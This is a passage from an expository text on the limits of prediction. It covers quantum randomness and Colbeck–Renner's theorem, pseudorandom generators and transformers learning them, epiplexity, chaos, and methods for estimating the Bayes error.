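Bell's argument leaves open whether extra information could improve a prediction without making it certain. Colbeck and Renner (2012), in *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes*, consider a parameter Z that would let anyone who knows it predict better than the quantum probabilities allow, while those probabilities remain correct for everyone else. In the two-input problem, whether the slot number is below 5 is a parameter of this kind.

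Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, proved that no such parameter exists for quantum measurements, under these assumptions:

- Experimenters can choose their measurements freely. The choice can be independent of everything except events that it could have influenced without a signal travelling faster than light.
- Quantum theory gives the right probabilities, and it can describe every process as a reversible change if the description includes the surroundings.
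- The extra information is available at any time, and it doesn't matter when or where someone looks it up.

The proof uses a pair of particles like those in a Bell test, but with N possible measurements on each side. These form a chain that alternates between Alice and Bob. Neighbouring measurements almost always give the same result, but the two at the ends of the chain almost always give opposite results. Suppose some extra information made +1 more likely for the first measurement. It would also have to make +1 more likely for the second, the third and so on to the last. But the last result is almost always the opposite of the first, so the information would also have to make +1 less likely there. The information can therefore improve predictions only as far as the rare exceptions to these patterns allow. The total probability of these exceptions shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the possible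 improvement approaches zero as N grows. The last part of the proof extends this result from these pairs to other quantum systems.

The theorem applies to systems in a *pure state*, for which the quantum description is as complete as the theory allows. Many real devices are not in a pure state. For instance, if a laser's power fluctuates, someone who measures the fluctuations may be able to predict its results better.

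*Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) objects that the theorem doesn't clearly separate extra variables that someone could observe and use from those that determine the results but are inaccessible. It argues that inaccessible variables might still determine the results. That would matter for whether the world is deterministic, but it would not help anyone predict them.

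The best-known example is de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them in a way that depends instantly on distant events. The theory is deterministic and reproduces the quantum correlations. Colbeck and Renner conclude that it must violate their free-choice assumption, which is stricter than the everyday idea of a free choice. But in the theory's standard form, nobody can learn the positions precisely enough to improve on the quantum probabilities. The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic, because every result occurs in some branch of the world, but observers can't know in advance which result they will see. The Bayes error of a quantum coin flip is therefore 0.5 on all these views, whether or not something determines the result.

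### Certified randomness

Bell tests are useful for generating random numbers. Examining a list of bits can't prove that it is random, because someone may have written it down beforehand, so certifying randomness requires evidence about the process that produced the bits. If two separated devices achieve an average S above 2, their results can't all come from a prepared list, even if a dishonest manufacturer built the devices.

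This seems circular, because Alice and Bob need random choices of measurement to run the test. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024) addresses the problem in an experiment with superconducting circuits. The experiment starts from choices that are only partly random and uses a Bell test to produce bits that are closer to perfectly random.

The experiment in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) needed only one remote quantum computer. A client uses a short random seed to generate test circuits, sends them to the quantum computer, which it doesn't trust, and checks the results. Such results are very hard to imitate on an ordinary computer, so a machine that passes the check must have produced new randomness. This guarantee is weaker than a Bell test's in one respect, because it would fail if someone found a fast way to imitate the circuits on an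 ordinary computer.

### A neural network and a quantum generator

Quantum theory describes an ideal measurement, but a real generator also picks up noise from its electronics. In *Machine Learning Cryptanalysis of a Quantum Random Number Generator*, Truong, Haw and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network could predict the combined output. Their generator uses a laser to measure the fluctuations that light has even in a vacuum. They recorded its signal at eight stages of processing, first with the laser off, which left only electronic noise, and then with the laser on.

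At each stage, the network trained on 5 million numbers and learned to predict the next number from the previous 100. The baseline always guessed the most common number, which is the best constant guess. With the laser off, the network beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations at four of the eight stages, and at one of these it was right more than six times as often as the baseline. With the laser on, it beat the baseline at only one stage.

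One success in eight is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce at least one result that far above the baseline about 17% of the time. There was also a physical explanation, since radio and mobile phone signals had leaked into the measurements and at that stage were stronger than the quantum signal. After a filter removed most of them, the network no longer beat the constant guess. The network had therefore predicted the interference rather than the quantum fluctuations, which is consistent with Colbeck and Renner's theorem.

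The generator's final step scrambles the numbers with a cryptographic function to remove any remaining influence of the electronics. After training on 125 million of these final 8-bit numbers, the network predicted new ones 0.39% of the time, which is the 1 in 256 expected by chance. The scrambling makes this result hard to interpret, since it would hide most patterns from a neural network whatever their source. (The network also failed on a simple pseudorandom generator once its sequence took long enough to repeat.)

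Later work supports this caution. In *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs*, Mongia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used a network of the same design, standard statistical tests and two other measures of randomness to compare a generator based on pairs of quantum particles with ChaCha20, a pseudorandom generator used in cryptography. Their results agree with an earlier theorem that, after this kind of scrambling, no one can tell from the bits alone whether they came from a quantum source. A network's failure to predict such bits is therefore no evidence that they are quantum.

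### Two meanings of "epistemic"

Researchers often describe these differences with the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The terms are hard to apply, as the coin toss shows. The uncertainty looks aleatoric to someone who sees only the results, but a camera pointed at the throw would remove some of it.

In June 2026, Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argued that machine learning researchers use two criteria for epistemic uncertainty that can contradict each other. One is a definition. In a widely cited phrase from 2017, Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". The other is a measure. Let J stand for the unknown facts about the process. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the outcome given the data so far, and it has two parts:

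total = (average entropy if J were also known) + (information that J carries about the outcome).

The first part is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. The definition and the measure agree in simple cases. For example, if J is the unknown bias of a coin, more flips reveal it, and the epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

Young constructs a case in which they disagree. A single fair coin flip permanently sets J to 0 or 1. The input is either 0 or 1. At input 0, each label is a new fair coin flip independent of J, and at input 1, the label always equals J. All the training data come from input 0, and the model has to predict the label at input 1.

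A million training examples contain no information about J, so the best forecast is 0.5 and the uncertainty remains 1 bit. Someone who knew J would have no uncertainty, so the measure counts the whole bit as epistemic. The bit can't be epistemic under the definition, because no amount of training data removes it, even though a single label from input 1 would. A drug tested only on adults could present a similar problem if it affects children in a way that no number of adult patients would reveal.

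The disagreement remains if the labels at input 1 are noisy. If they match J only 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic. Examples from input 0 never reduce the epistemic part, but one label from input 1 reduces it to 0.21 bits on average, and three labels reduce it to 0.06.

A few training examples from input 1 would make the definition correct again in theory, but perhaps not in practice. In the version without noise, if a share η of the examples come from input 1, the average uncertainty after n examples is (1 − η)ⁿ bits. If η is one in a million, the first 1,000 examples remove only about 0.1% of the uncertainty.

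Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds:

| Kind of uncertainty | What can remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if J is known | The next flip of a coin whose bias is known |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | A coin's unknown bias |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The label at input 1 |

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree. This fails in the noisy version of the problem because all the networks learn that the best forecast is 0.5, so they agree. Young trained groups of eight networks and found that the estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits, although the true value was 0.53 bits throughout. Someone who relied on the estimate would conclude that there was almost nothing left to learn,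 even though a single new observation would have helped a great deal.

### Is "reducible in principle" enough?

On a less literal definition, epistemic uncertainty is whatever some data could reduce in principle, and data from input 1 would qualify. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction but points out that it makes reducibility depend on which data are allowed, as the three-way division does. Young also argues that common practice still follows the literal definition. For example, some systems collect more data from the same source when epistemic uncertainty is high, and researchers often test an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by checking that it falls as the dataset grows.

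The reply keeps the definition technically correct, but it is less useful for deciding what to do next, because "reducible in principle" doesn't distinguish a problem that needs more data from one that needs different data.

It also leaves open whether new inputs count. In Young's problem, one observation reveals J, which improves every later prediction at input 1. Measuring a coin's speed and spin during a toss helps predict only that toss. The uncertainty about an ordinary coin toss is mostly epistemic if "in principle" includes such measurements, but aleatoric if it covers only training data with the same inputs.

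New information can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without changing the total. In Young's example, two fair coins are flipped independently. The forecaster predicts the result of one, and J is the result of the other. Knowing J wouldn't help, so the outcome's 1 bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. If the forecaster then learns whether the coins match, J would reveal the outcome, so the whole bit becomes epistemic. The best forecast is still 0.5 until the forecaster sees J.

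## Can a fully determined sequence be as unpredictable as coin flips?

In the coin toss and the quantum measurement, the predictor lacks information. A predictor can also fail with all the information it needs, because working out the answer would take too long. Computers rely on this when they need random numbers. A program usually takes a short random *seed* and calculates a long sequence from it. Anyone with the program and the seed can calculate the same sequence, so with those inputs the Bayes error is zero. But cryptographers believe that some of these sequences are as hard to predict as coin flips without the seed.

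With unlimited computing power, a predictor could guess almost every bit of a long pseudorandom sequence without being told the seed. Suppose a known program turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The predictor lists all 2¹²⁸ seeds and the sequence each one produces. It guesses each bit by majority vote among the seeds that still fit, then crosses out those that were wrong. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds, so the predictor makes at most 128 mistakes in a million guesses. But a computer that checked a billion billion seeds per second would need about 11 trillion years to go through the list once.

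### Pseudorandom generators and Yao's theorem

A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic program that expands a seed of k random bits into a longer sequence of n bits, which no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. A test is a program that reads a sequence and outputs 1 or 0. Its *advantage* is the difference between the probability that it outputs 1 on a generated sequence and the probability that it outputs 1 on n fair coin flips.

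"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The advantage of every efficient test must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power as the seed gets longer. (Martin-Löf randomness is stricter, because its tests can take any amount of time.)

Andrew Yao's 1982 theorem connects these tests to prediction. According to MIT's *Pseudorandom Generators*, a generator is pseudorandom if and only if it is "next-bit unpredictable", meaning that no efficient predictor that sees the earlier bits can guess the next one correctly noticeably more than half the time.

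The easy direction is showing that a predictor that beats chance can be used to tell generated sequences from coin flips. Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* turns the predictor into a test that outputs 1 whenever the predictor's guess is correct. On coin flips, the test outputs 1 exactly half the time, so if the predictor is right with probability ½ + ε on generated sequences, the test has an advantage of ε.

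The other direction turns a test into a predictor. Let Pᵢ be the probability that the test outputs 1 when the first i bits come from the generator and the rest are coin flips. P₀ is then the probability for pure coin flips, and Pₙ is the probability for a fully generated sequence. If Pₙ is larger than P₀ by δ, at least one of the n steps between them must raise the probability by δ/n or more. Suppose this happens at bit i. The predictor for that bit works as follows:

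1. Take the first i − 1 bits from the generator, add a random guess for bit i, and fill in the rest with coin flips.
2. Run the test. If it outputs 1, keep the guess. If it outputs 0, predict the opposite.

This works because the test outputs 1 more often when the guess is correct. The predictor is right with probability ½ + Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁, which is at least ½ + δ/n. For example, a test with an advantage of 0.1 on 1,000-bit sequences gives a predictor that is right at least 50.01% of the time on some bit. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* states the theorem with the same factor-of-n loss in advantage. According to Reyzin, Yao found the proof after the original paper appeared and never published it.

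The theorem also covers neural networks. A model that takes a feasible amount of computing to train and use is an efficient predictor, so it can't predict the output of a true pseudorandom generator noticeably better than chance.

### An unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. *Crypto Basics 1* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026) describes how to build them from *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

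A proof that one-way functions exist would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes, no generator would be secure, because it is easy to check whether a seed produces a given sequence, so it would also be easy to find the seed.

In practice, people rely on ciphers that have withstood many attempts to break them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites JAX, a software library for machine learning, which produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Predicting these numbers without the seed would require a weakness in the cipher.

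### A generator that fails

Many common generators are built for speed and don't meet this standard. A *linear congruential generator* calculates each number from the last one:

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 1, it produces

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then starts again. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once, so counting frequencies reveals nothing. But an observer who knows that m is 16 needs only the first three numbers to predict the rest. They differ by 7 and then by 3. Each difference is a times the previous one, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 16, and only a = 5 does. Then c = 8 − 5 × 1 = 3, and the next number is 5 × 11 + 3 = 58, which leaves a remainder of 10.

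Writing the numbers in binary shows another weakness.

| Binary digit | Values over the 16 steps | Repeats after |
|---|---|---|
| Eights | 0111 0111 1000 1000 | 16 steps |
| Fours | 0000 1111 0000 1111 | 8 steps |
| Twos | 0011 0011 0011 0011 | 4 steps |
| Ones | 1010 1010 1010 1010 | 2 steps |

After eight numbers, an observer can predict the rest without knowing a or c. Each new number has the same lower three digits as the number eight steps earlier, and the opposite top digit.

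Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, note that a larger version of this generator, with an 88-bit internal state, passes BigCrush, a well-known collection of demanding statistical tests. But BigCrush is a fixed list, and a generator is pseudorandom only if it passes every efficient test, including those that exploit its formula.

The Mersenne Twister, another widely used generator, has a similar weakness. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) explains that each new number in its internal state depends on only three of the previous 624. Someone who sees 624 outputs in a row can therefore calculate all later ones exactly. A transformer in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) predicted the outputs with only 70–80% accuracy.

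### What transformers can learn

Tao and colleagues trained transformers on linear congruential sequences and tested them on sequences with new values of a and c. With a fixed modulus m, the networks learned to predict generators with m up to 2³². For m = 2,048, a one-layer network was enough, and its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on because it had learned the pattern in the table above. It copied the lowest k binary digits from the number 2ᵏ steps earlier, then used the simpler sequence that remained to predict the higher digits.

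*Permuted congruential generators* hide this pattern by scrambling each number from a linear congruential generator before outputting it. A small version with a 16-bit state combines the upper and lower halves of the state into 8 bits, then rotates those bits by an amount that depends on the state's top three bits. NumPy, a standard library for numerical computing, uses a 128-bit version by default.

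In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks on about a million sequences from each type of generator, again testing them on new values of a and c. A single network trained on several types was over 90% accurate when given 512 numbers of a new sequence, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. Networks trained on only one type were almost perfect after 128 numbers.

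The networks could also predict generators that revealed less of each number. When an unscrambled generator with a 16-bit state released only the top bit of each number, a network predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy.

The networks needed more context as the modulus grew. To reach 90% accuracy on one scrambled type, they had to see about ½√m numbers, which is 128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²², the largest modulus tested. Tao and Barkeshli calculate that only about five outputs contain enough information to identify a, c and the seed, so an unlimited predictor that knew the generator's design could predict the rest of the sequence from those.

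If the same rule held for NumPy's generator, a network would need about nine billion billion numbers. A conventional attack is much more practical. One from 2020, which Tao and Barkeshli describe, recovers the full-size generator's internal state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. It requires the multiplier a and the modulus, which the transformers were not given.

Training also became harder as the modulus grew. For m = 2²⁰, a network trained from scratch for 75,000 steps predicted the 640th number with only 4% accuracy. Another network reached 97% after training for just as long, but it started from a network that had learned m = 2¹⁸, and its training data at first included a few sequences from that smaller generator. Nearly all of the first network's error was therefore excess loss, even though it had made almost no progress in training, just as it would have on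 real noise.

### Structure and noise for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues propose a way to divide data into structure and noise that depends on the observer's computing power. They consider all programs P that can calculate the probability of a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

This is the length of a two-part code, with a limit on the model's running time. The length of the best program in bits is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures structure. That program's expected log loss on the whole dataset is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures noise.

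| Data (n bits) | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | About n | Close to zero |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Output of a pseudorandom generator | About n | Close to zero |

By ordinary entropy, the last row would belong with the second. A million bits generated from a 128-bit seed have an entropy of at most 128 bits, but if the generator is secure, their time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits.

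The proof turns a successful model into a test. The test outputs 1 whenever an efficient model gives an n-bit sequence a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾, which means the model can compress it by at least t bits. By Ville's theorem, coin flips produce such a sequence with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. The generator can't produce such sequences noticeably more often, because the test would then distinguish its output from coin flips. Adding up these probabilities for every t shows that the model saves at most about two bits on average, however long the sequence is.

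Aaronson anticipated this idea in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*. If a simple rule governs a system, a program only about log t bits long can calculate its state after t steps. The state therefore looks complex only to an observer who doesn't have time to run that program.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrate the division with *cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates. All the rules are deterministic and about equally short, but the results were very different:

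- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 updates just move the whole pattern 48 places. The models learned this quickly, and both measures were low.
- Rule 30 scrambles the row. The models made no progress, so the data counted as pure noise.
- Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. The loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more about them, which gave a high epiplexity and a moderate time-bounded entropy.

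More computing power usually raises epiplexity and lowers time-bounded entropy, because the observer can find more structure. Rule 54 was an exception in another experiment. Above a certain amount of computing, the best model worked out the intermediate rows instead of jumping to the last. Epiplexity then fell abruptly, probably because this model had learned the short underlying rule instead of a long list of patterns.

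Another experiment combined missing information with limited computation. The models had to predict four updates of rule 30 with up to five starting cells hidden. Their log loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, which is the irreducible loss. But the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the models were trying every combination of hidden values.

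### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information training has put into them. The simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level:

epiplexity ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(zᵢ)],

where Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on example zᵢ. On coin flips the loss never falls, so the area is zero. On very simple data it falls at once, so the area is small. A long, steady decline gives a large area.

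Laplace's rule provides an example with exact probabilities. Over a million flips of the 70/30 coin, its total log loss is about 881,000 bits. Only about 10 of those bits are in the area above the final level, which is the extra loss from having to learn the coin's bias, and the rest is noise.

Finzi and colleagues point out two gaps in the argument for this estimate. The argument subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound on the difference, and it doesn't show that the implied short program would run within the time limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) partly fills the first gap by proving that, apart from a correction term, the area is at least the description length of the trained network, measured relative to the networks that the same training procedure tends to produce.

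*Requential coding* is a more rigorous method, which *Requential Coding* (2026) develops in detail. A "student" network trains on examples that a "teacher" generates, and a message specifies which examples the receiver needs to rebuild the student. The length of the message is roughly the sum of the divergences between teacher and student at each step. Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger but tends to rank datasets in a similar order. Requential coding is 2 to 10 times slower.

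Both estimates depend on how well the training went. For the generator with m = 2²⁰, the loss curve of the network trained from scratch would suggest almost pure noise, but the other network's results show that there was structure to learn.

### Does more structure make data more useful?

Finzi and colleagues suggest that training on data with high epiplexity should help models learn skills that carry over to other tasks, though they stress that its structure may be irrelevant to any particular task. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call this hypothesis "largely untested" and test it. They trained one model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on other tasks, but with only five points the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05).

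Using epiplexity to choose training data gave models with 1.3 billion parameters an average accuracy of 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% for ordinary sampling. For smaller models, the lead over the earlier method was only 0.1 points, well within the variation between training runs.

*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally provides a signal that takes little compute and that a network could learn from directly at each training step. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to markets, where a model could learn about sell-offs and vanishing liquidity from a simulator of financial crises. If the model already has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated prices can fall sharply, because there is much less left to learn.

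### Chaos

Chaotic systems are also deterministic, but imperfect measurement makes them unpredictable. A simple example takes a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping the whole-number part each time. Before each doubling, the system outputs 1 if the number is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. These outputs are the binary digits of the starting number, in order. If the starting number is chosen uniformly at random, the digits are exactly independent fair coin flips.

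Someone who knows the first ten binary digits of the starting number can predict ten outcomes, after which the Bayes error is 0.5. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the remaining digits can't be computed from the first ten. Halving the measurement error adds only one more predictable outcome.

The Lorenz system, three equations based on a simplified model of air currents, behaves similarly. Small errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each *Lyapunov time*, so a forecast loses about 1.4 binary digits of precision. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the system's state 30 Lyapunov times ahead from a starting point known to 10 binary digits. Over that time, errors grow enough to erase about 43 digits, and the model did no better than one that wasn't given the starting point. It did learn roughly how often the system visits each region. That far ahead, these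 frequencies are the best forecast, just as 70% heads is the best forecast for the 70/30 coin.

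## How is the Bayes error estimated when the process is unknown?

The Bayes error can be calculated exactly when the true probabilities are known, as with a coin of known bias. Nobody knows them for photographs or medical records, so researchers have to estimate the Bayes error from data. Without an estimate, as *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) points out, they may keep trying to reach an accuracy that no classifier can achieve.

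### Why the limit is hard to find

Any model's true error rate is an upper bound on the Bayes error. If a network is wrong 8% of the time on a very large held-out set, the Bayes error is at most about 8%, but it could be zero. A useful lower bound requires evidence that every possible model would make mistakes.

Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs. In one process, each input's label is set by one coin flip and never changes, so the Bayes error is 0. In another, a new coin flip sets the label every time an input appears, so the Bayes error is 0.5. The data look the same until an input repeats, and a sample of 100 examples has only a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat. With a billion billion inputs, even a billion examples would probably contain none.

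Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that no estimator converges to the Bayes error at a guaranteed rate for every process. For any estimator and any sequence of accuracy targets that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, however slowly, some process makes the estimator's average error exceed the target at infinitely many sample sizes. Some estimators do converge to the Bayes error for every process, because Stone's theorem guarantees learning rules whose error approaches it, but without further assumptions nobody can say how much data they will need. Learning has the same limitation, since no classification rule approaches the Bayes error at a specified rate for all processes, as Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) explain in *Slow Rates of Convergence*.

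The usual extra assumption is that similar inputs have similar probabilities (smoothness). In *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy*, Honorio and Jaakkola (2013) assume that the density of inputs in each class can't change faster than a fixed rate. For an input that is a single number, they divide its range into bins, measure the share of each class that falls into each bin, and add up the smaller of the two shares from each bin. If the two classes are equally common, half this total is the estimated Bayes error. At 95% confidence, the true value could be up to 9 percentage points above the estimate with 10,000 examples of each class, and up to about 1 point above with 100 million. The estimate could be too high by a larger amount, which depends on how quickly the densities can change.

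The Bayes error is much harder to estimate when each input consists of many numbers. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) proves that, under a similar smoothness assumption, the typical error of its estimator shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/(d+1)), where N is the number of examples and d is how many numbers describe each input (3,072 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels). At that rate, halving the estimator's error takes four times as much data when d is 1 and about 2,000 times as much when d is 10.

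### Bounds from nearest neighbours

Cover and Hart's result provides a lower bound as well as an upper one. If L is the long-run error rate of the nearest neighbour rule, then L is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error. Solving for R gives

(1 − √(1 − 2L))/2 ≤ R ≤ L.

In the two-input problem, L is 0.33, so the Bayes error must be between 0.21 and 0.33. The true value is 0.25.

Voting among more neighbours narrows the range. Devroye (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, proved a bound for any odd number of neighbours from five upwards. The long-run error is at most 20% above the Bayes error with 11 neighbours, and at most 4% above it with 101. (These are percentages of the Bayes error, not percentage points.)

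L is the nearest neighbour rule's error with unlimited data, so it can't be measured directly. Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh showed that for smooth distributions, the rule's error after M examples differs from L by an amount proportional to 1/M^(2/d), where d is the number of values in each input. When d is 20, halving that difference takes about 1,000 times as much data. If the measured error is still well above L, the formula gives a lower bound that is too high and may exceed the Bayes error.

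Other methods measure how much the two classes overlap. The function min(p, 1 − p) has a sharp corner at one half, which makes its average hard to estimate directly. As *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (2018) describes, many researchers therefore replace it with a smooth function, which gives bounds on the Bayes error instead of a single value.

### Fano's inequality

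Robert Fano derived another lower bound in the early 1950s, starting from entropy. For a predictor with error rate e and K possible outcomes, *Fano's inequality* is

H(Y|X) ≤ H(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

where H(Y|X) is the average entropy of the outcome given the input, and H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

This follows from counting the bits needed to tell someone the outcome when they already know the guess. Saying whether the guess was right takes H(e) bits on average. When it was wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, saying which of the other K − 1 outcomes occurred takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits. The remaining uncertainty about the outcome is therefore at most H(e) + e log₂(K − 1) bits.

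For a fair die, the entropy is 2.58 bits, and the smallest e that satisfies the inequality is 5/6, which is exactly the Bayes error. The bound is usually looser. In the two-input problem, the average entropy is 0.72 bits, and the inequality gives an error of at least 0.20, compared with the true 0.25. Because this problem has only two outcomes, applying the inequality to each input separately gives the exact error. The minimum is 0.1 after a and 0.4 after b, which averages 0.25.

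The inequality requires a lower bound on the entropy, but a model's log loss is an upper bound. Suppose a model hasn't learned the deterministic rule that produces the outcomes, and forecasts 0.5 for each one. Its log loss is 1 bit. Substituting this for the entropy in the inequality would give a Bayes error of 0.5, when the true value is 0.

### Averaging soft labels

A *soft label* gives the probability of each class instead of naming one class. If soft labels are available, estimating the Bayes error is easy. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, take the probability of the less likely class for each example and average the results:

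estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

Suppose five examples have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.7 of belonging to class 1. The less likely class then has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.3, so the estimated Bayes error is their mean, 0.2.

The formula doesn't use the inputs, so the number of values describing each input doesn't matter. A hospital could apply it to doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without collecting patient data. With exact soft labels for 10,000 randomly chosen examples, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error.

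### Why too few labels give a low estimate

Exact soft labels are rarely available, so researchers often ask several people to label each example and use the share who choose each class. The table shows the average result for the same five examples, assuming each person's label is an independent draw from the true probabilities.

| Probability of class 1 | Exact value | 1 label | 3 labels | 10 labels | 50 labels |
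|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.353 | 0.395 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.300 |
| Average (the estimate) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.188 | 0.199 |

With one label per example, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero for any dataset, even one whose labels are coin flips. With more labels, the estimate is still too low on average, because the formula uses the share of whichever class got fewer votes, and this isn't always the less likely class. Suppose three people each choose class 1 with probability 0.6, and two of them choose class 0. The formula records 1/3, the share for class 1, although the less likely class is class 0, whose share is 2/3.

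Ishida and colleagues prove that the average share of labels for the less likely class estimates the Bayes error without bias, even with one label per example. But this requires knowing the Bayes-optimal guess for every example, meaning the class that is truly more likely.

They also give a limit on how large the bias can be, but it is too weak to be useful. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the random-label experiments, has 10,000 test images, and another dataset provides about 50 human labels for each. If the ten classes are merged into two, this limit allows a bias of up to 0.557, according to *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). (The formula as Ishida and colleagues printed it gives about 0.415.) The Bayes error for two classes can't exceed 0.5, so a limit of 0.557 doesn't rule anything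 out.

Ushio and colleagues prove a much tighter limit. For an example with probability p and m labels, the estimate is too low on average by at most the smaller of

p(1 − p)/(m|2p − 1|) and √(π/(2m)).

The bias therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m away from one half, but may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m close to it. The table shows the same pattern, with most of the bias coming from the example at 0.6.

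The total bias thus depends on how many examples are ambiguous, and a good model's error rate puts an upper limit on that number. A Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to images, had an error rate of 0.05% on the two-class problem. If the Bayes error is no higher than this, the less likely class has a probability of 0.1 or more for at most 0.5% of the images. Ushio and colleagues calculate from this that the bias is at most 0.00276, a limit about 200 times smaller than the earlier one.

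### Why calibrated labels are not enough

Soft labels can also come from a model or from one person's stated confidence, but these labels may be systematically wrong. When Ishida and colleagues used a neural network's probabilities in the formula, the estimate tended to be too low because the network was overconfident.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast is 70%. Requiring calibration is one remedy, but a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing one day from another. If it rains on 30% of all days, forecasting 30% every day is perfectly calibrated.

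Ushio and colleagues use a constant predictor to show that a calibrated predictor can give a misleading estimate. If the input completely determines the class and the two classes are equally common, the Bayes error is 0. A predictor that gives every example a probability of 0.5 is calibrated, but applying the formula to its labels gives an estimate of 0.5. In the two-input problem, a constant forecast of 0.65 is calibrated and gives an estimate of 0.35, which is the Bayes error when the input is hidden.

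In general, perfectly calibrated labels give the Bayes error of a predictor that has only the label, not the input behind it. If the label comes from the input alone, this error is never below the true Bayes error, but it may be far above it.

### Isotonic calibration

The solution that Ushio and colleagues propose needs a soft label, possibly distorted, and one ordinary label for each example. It uses an existing method called *isotonic calibration*:

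1. Sort the examples by their soft labels, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with the sequence of numbers that never decreases and is closest to the ordinary labels in squared error.
3. Average min(p, 1 − p) over the new numbers.

Suppose the ordinary labels of five sorted examples are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. This gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 0.2. In a large dataset, the method averages over long runs of neighbouring examples, and these averages approach the true probabilities.

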